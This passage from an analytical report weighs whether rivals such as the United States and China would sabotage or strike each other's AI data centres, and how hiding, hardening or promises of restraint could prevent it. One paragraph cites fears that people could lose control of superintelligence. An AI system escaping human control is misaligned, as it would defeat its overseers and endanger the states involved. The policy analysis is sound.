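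B may not be able to tell a commercial project from a military one, since both use the same kinds of data centre. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's achievement to American state power. An ordinary commercial product could therefore look like the start of a bid for dominance.

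### How prevention can lead to preemption

If A expects B to sabotage its project, A can hide the project, speed it up, or strike first at whatever B would use for the sabotage, instead of giving the project up.

| What A does | What A must assume | How B may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the project | Its computers, electricity use and staff won't give it away | Attack on suspicion |
| Hurries the project | It can finish before B acts, and the finished system will protect it | Attack sooner |
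| Strikes B's means of attack | It knows what B would use, can disable it and can bear B's reply | Use those weapons before losing them |

Hiding the project makes B less likely to detect it. In the example, if B's chance of detection fell from 70 to 60 per cent, A could gain by starting a project in secret, and B would know this. B might then attack even if A had decided not to start one.

Hurrying can also backfire if A skips safety tests or if B concludes, as Israel did before the Osirak raid, that it has to attack at once.

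Only the last of the three is an attack on B, and it is preemptive if A believes that B's sabotage is close. The possibility of this attack can lead B to sabotage a project it would otherwise leave alone. Suppose B thinks that A's project has a 25 per cent chance of doing it 60 units of harm, and that retaliation for sabotage would do it 20. The expected harm from waiting is 15, so B waits. But suppose that A might also attack B's weapons if B waits, which would do B another 25 units of harm. Sabotage becomes B's better choice once B puts the chance of this attack above 20 per cent. The danger from the project hasn't changed, but B now attacks because it fears that A will strike first, and A can see that B has this reason.

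A could put B under similar pressure without attacking. If B relied on secret access to A's data centres, a routine security update might remove its only means of stopping the project without missiles, so B would have a reason to act early. If B meant to use missiles, A would have to attack B's bases to prevent their launch, and B might mistake this for the start of a strike on its nuclear forces.

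A would attack preemptively only if it preferred attacking a nuclear power to accepting a delay in its project. If sabotage would set the project back only a few months, A would usually do better to repair the damage. It might attack if it thought the delay would let B win the race and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The same belief about how much the winner would gain can therefore motivate both B's preventive attack and A's preemptive one.

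Global Times took a think tank's discussion of strikes as a preview of American policy, citing the think tank's close ties to officials. If the Chinese government agreed, it would have reason to disperse and conceal its data centres now, long before a crisis. Doing so would make China's AI projects harder for Washington to judge.

### Whether to protect the data centres

Supporters of MAIM and of hardening give nearly opposite advice about data centres. Delaney lists measures for someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. The United States could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. It could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor its projects and use a cyberattack instead of a bomb.

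In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the whole system of AI development more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They hope this would deter conflict and keep American progress from being disrupted.

Resilience would do most to reduce the preemptive motive. If A's project could survive sabotage, A would have no need to attack B's weapons first. But B would still fear what the project might produce, and would have lost a way to stop it. In the earlier example, B would attack a visible project unless the attack cost it more than 0.3. Strong enough protection would raise the cost above 0.3 and prevent the war, leaving A free to complete the project. B would, however, have a reason to strike before A finished building the protection.

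If A leaves its data centres exposed, B can wait longer because it can still stop the project later, but A stays afraid of sabotage. Exposed data centres also attract attacks from criminals and third countries, which A might blame on B.

### Promising not to use the lead

A could also weaken B's preventive motive by promising not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy.

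They think restraint is most difficult when rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose a rival puts these three chances at 50, 50 and 60 per cent. The overall risk is then 15 per cent. If the rival would attack at anything over 10 per cent, the United States would need to bring the chance of trampling below 40 per cent. If the rival were certain of the first two, that chance would have to fall below 10 per cent. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need the promise of restraint to hold only until then.

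A leader can make a promise believable by arranging to be penalized for breaking it, which theorists call tying hands. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the promise could damage their reputation. Patell and Guest see two reasons why this may fail.

First, the penalty for breaking the promise has to matter to the United States even after it has become much more powerful. If AI made the country vastly richer, a fine that seems enormous today might be trivial. The penalty also has to exceed what the most aggressive American government would hope to gain by trampling its rivals. Otherwise such a government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a country with overwhelming power may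 no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign rival either, especially if their country benefited.

Intentions can also change. A new president may have different aims, and so may the same president after gaining more power than anyone has had before. A rival could believe that the present government is sincere and still fear the government that will be in office when the AI is ready.

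Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a similar promise into the AI itself by training its systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build a replacement without this rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need to check that the rule was there and that no unrestricted copy existed, which again raises the problem of verifying what a neural network will do.

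Rendall and colleagues warn that people could lose control of superintelligence altogether. Even a completely reliable promise about how the United States would use the technology could not address this fear. A rival that trusted the American government might still attack because it didn't trust the system being built. Sharing or limiting the technology could address the fear. Patell and Guest mention a more drastic option, which is not to build superintelligence at all.

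### Reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider such a war improbable, at the other.

A country with better AI may not become powerful quickly enough to justify a war to stop it. CNAS stresses that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might fail. Rendall and colleagues cite similar doubts about how fast new ideas can get through procurement and production. These delays would give a rival time to copy the technology or prepare a defence. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because enemies adapt. If policymakers accept these arguments, preemptive and preventive wars over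 AGI should be unlikely.

China may currently be less alarmed than the theory of MAIM requires. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not yet in China's AI community, and Rendall and colleagues see no sign so far that China is determined to race. Such doubts reduce the motive for a preventive attack, but Delaney warns that they could leave China unprepared if American developers succeeded. A government that discovered the danger late would have little time to negotiate.

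States have also passed up better opportunities for preventive attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A country that attacked American or Chinese data centres today would be striking a state that already has a nuclear arsenal, in order to stop a weapon whose power nobody has yet seen.
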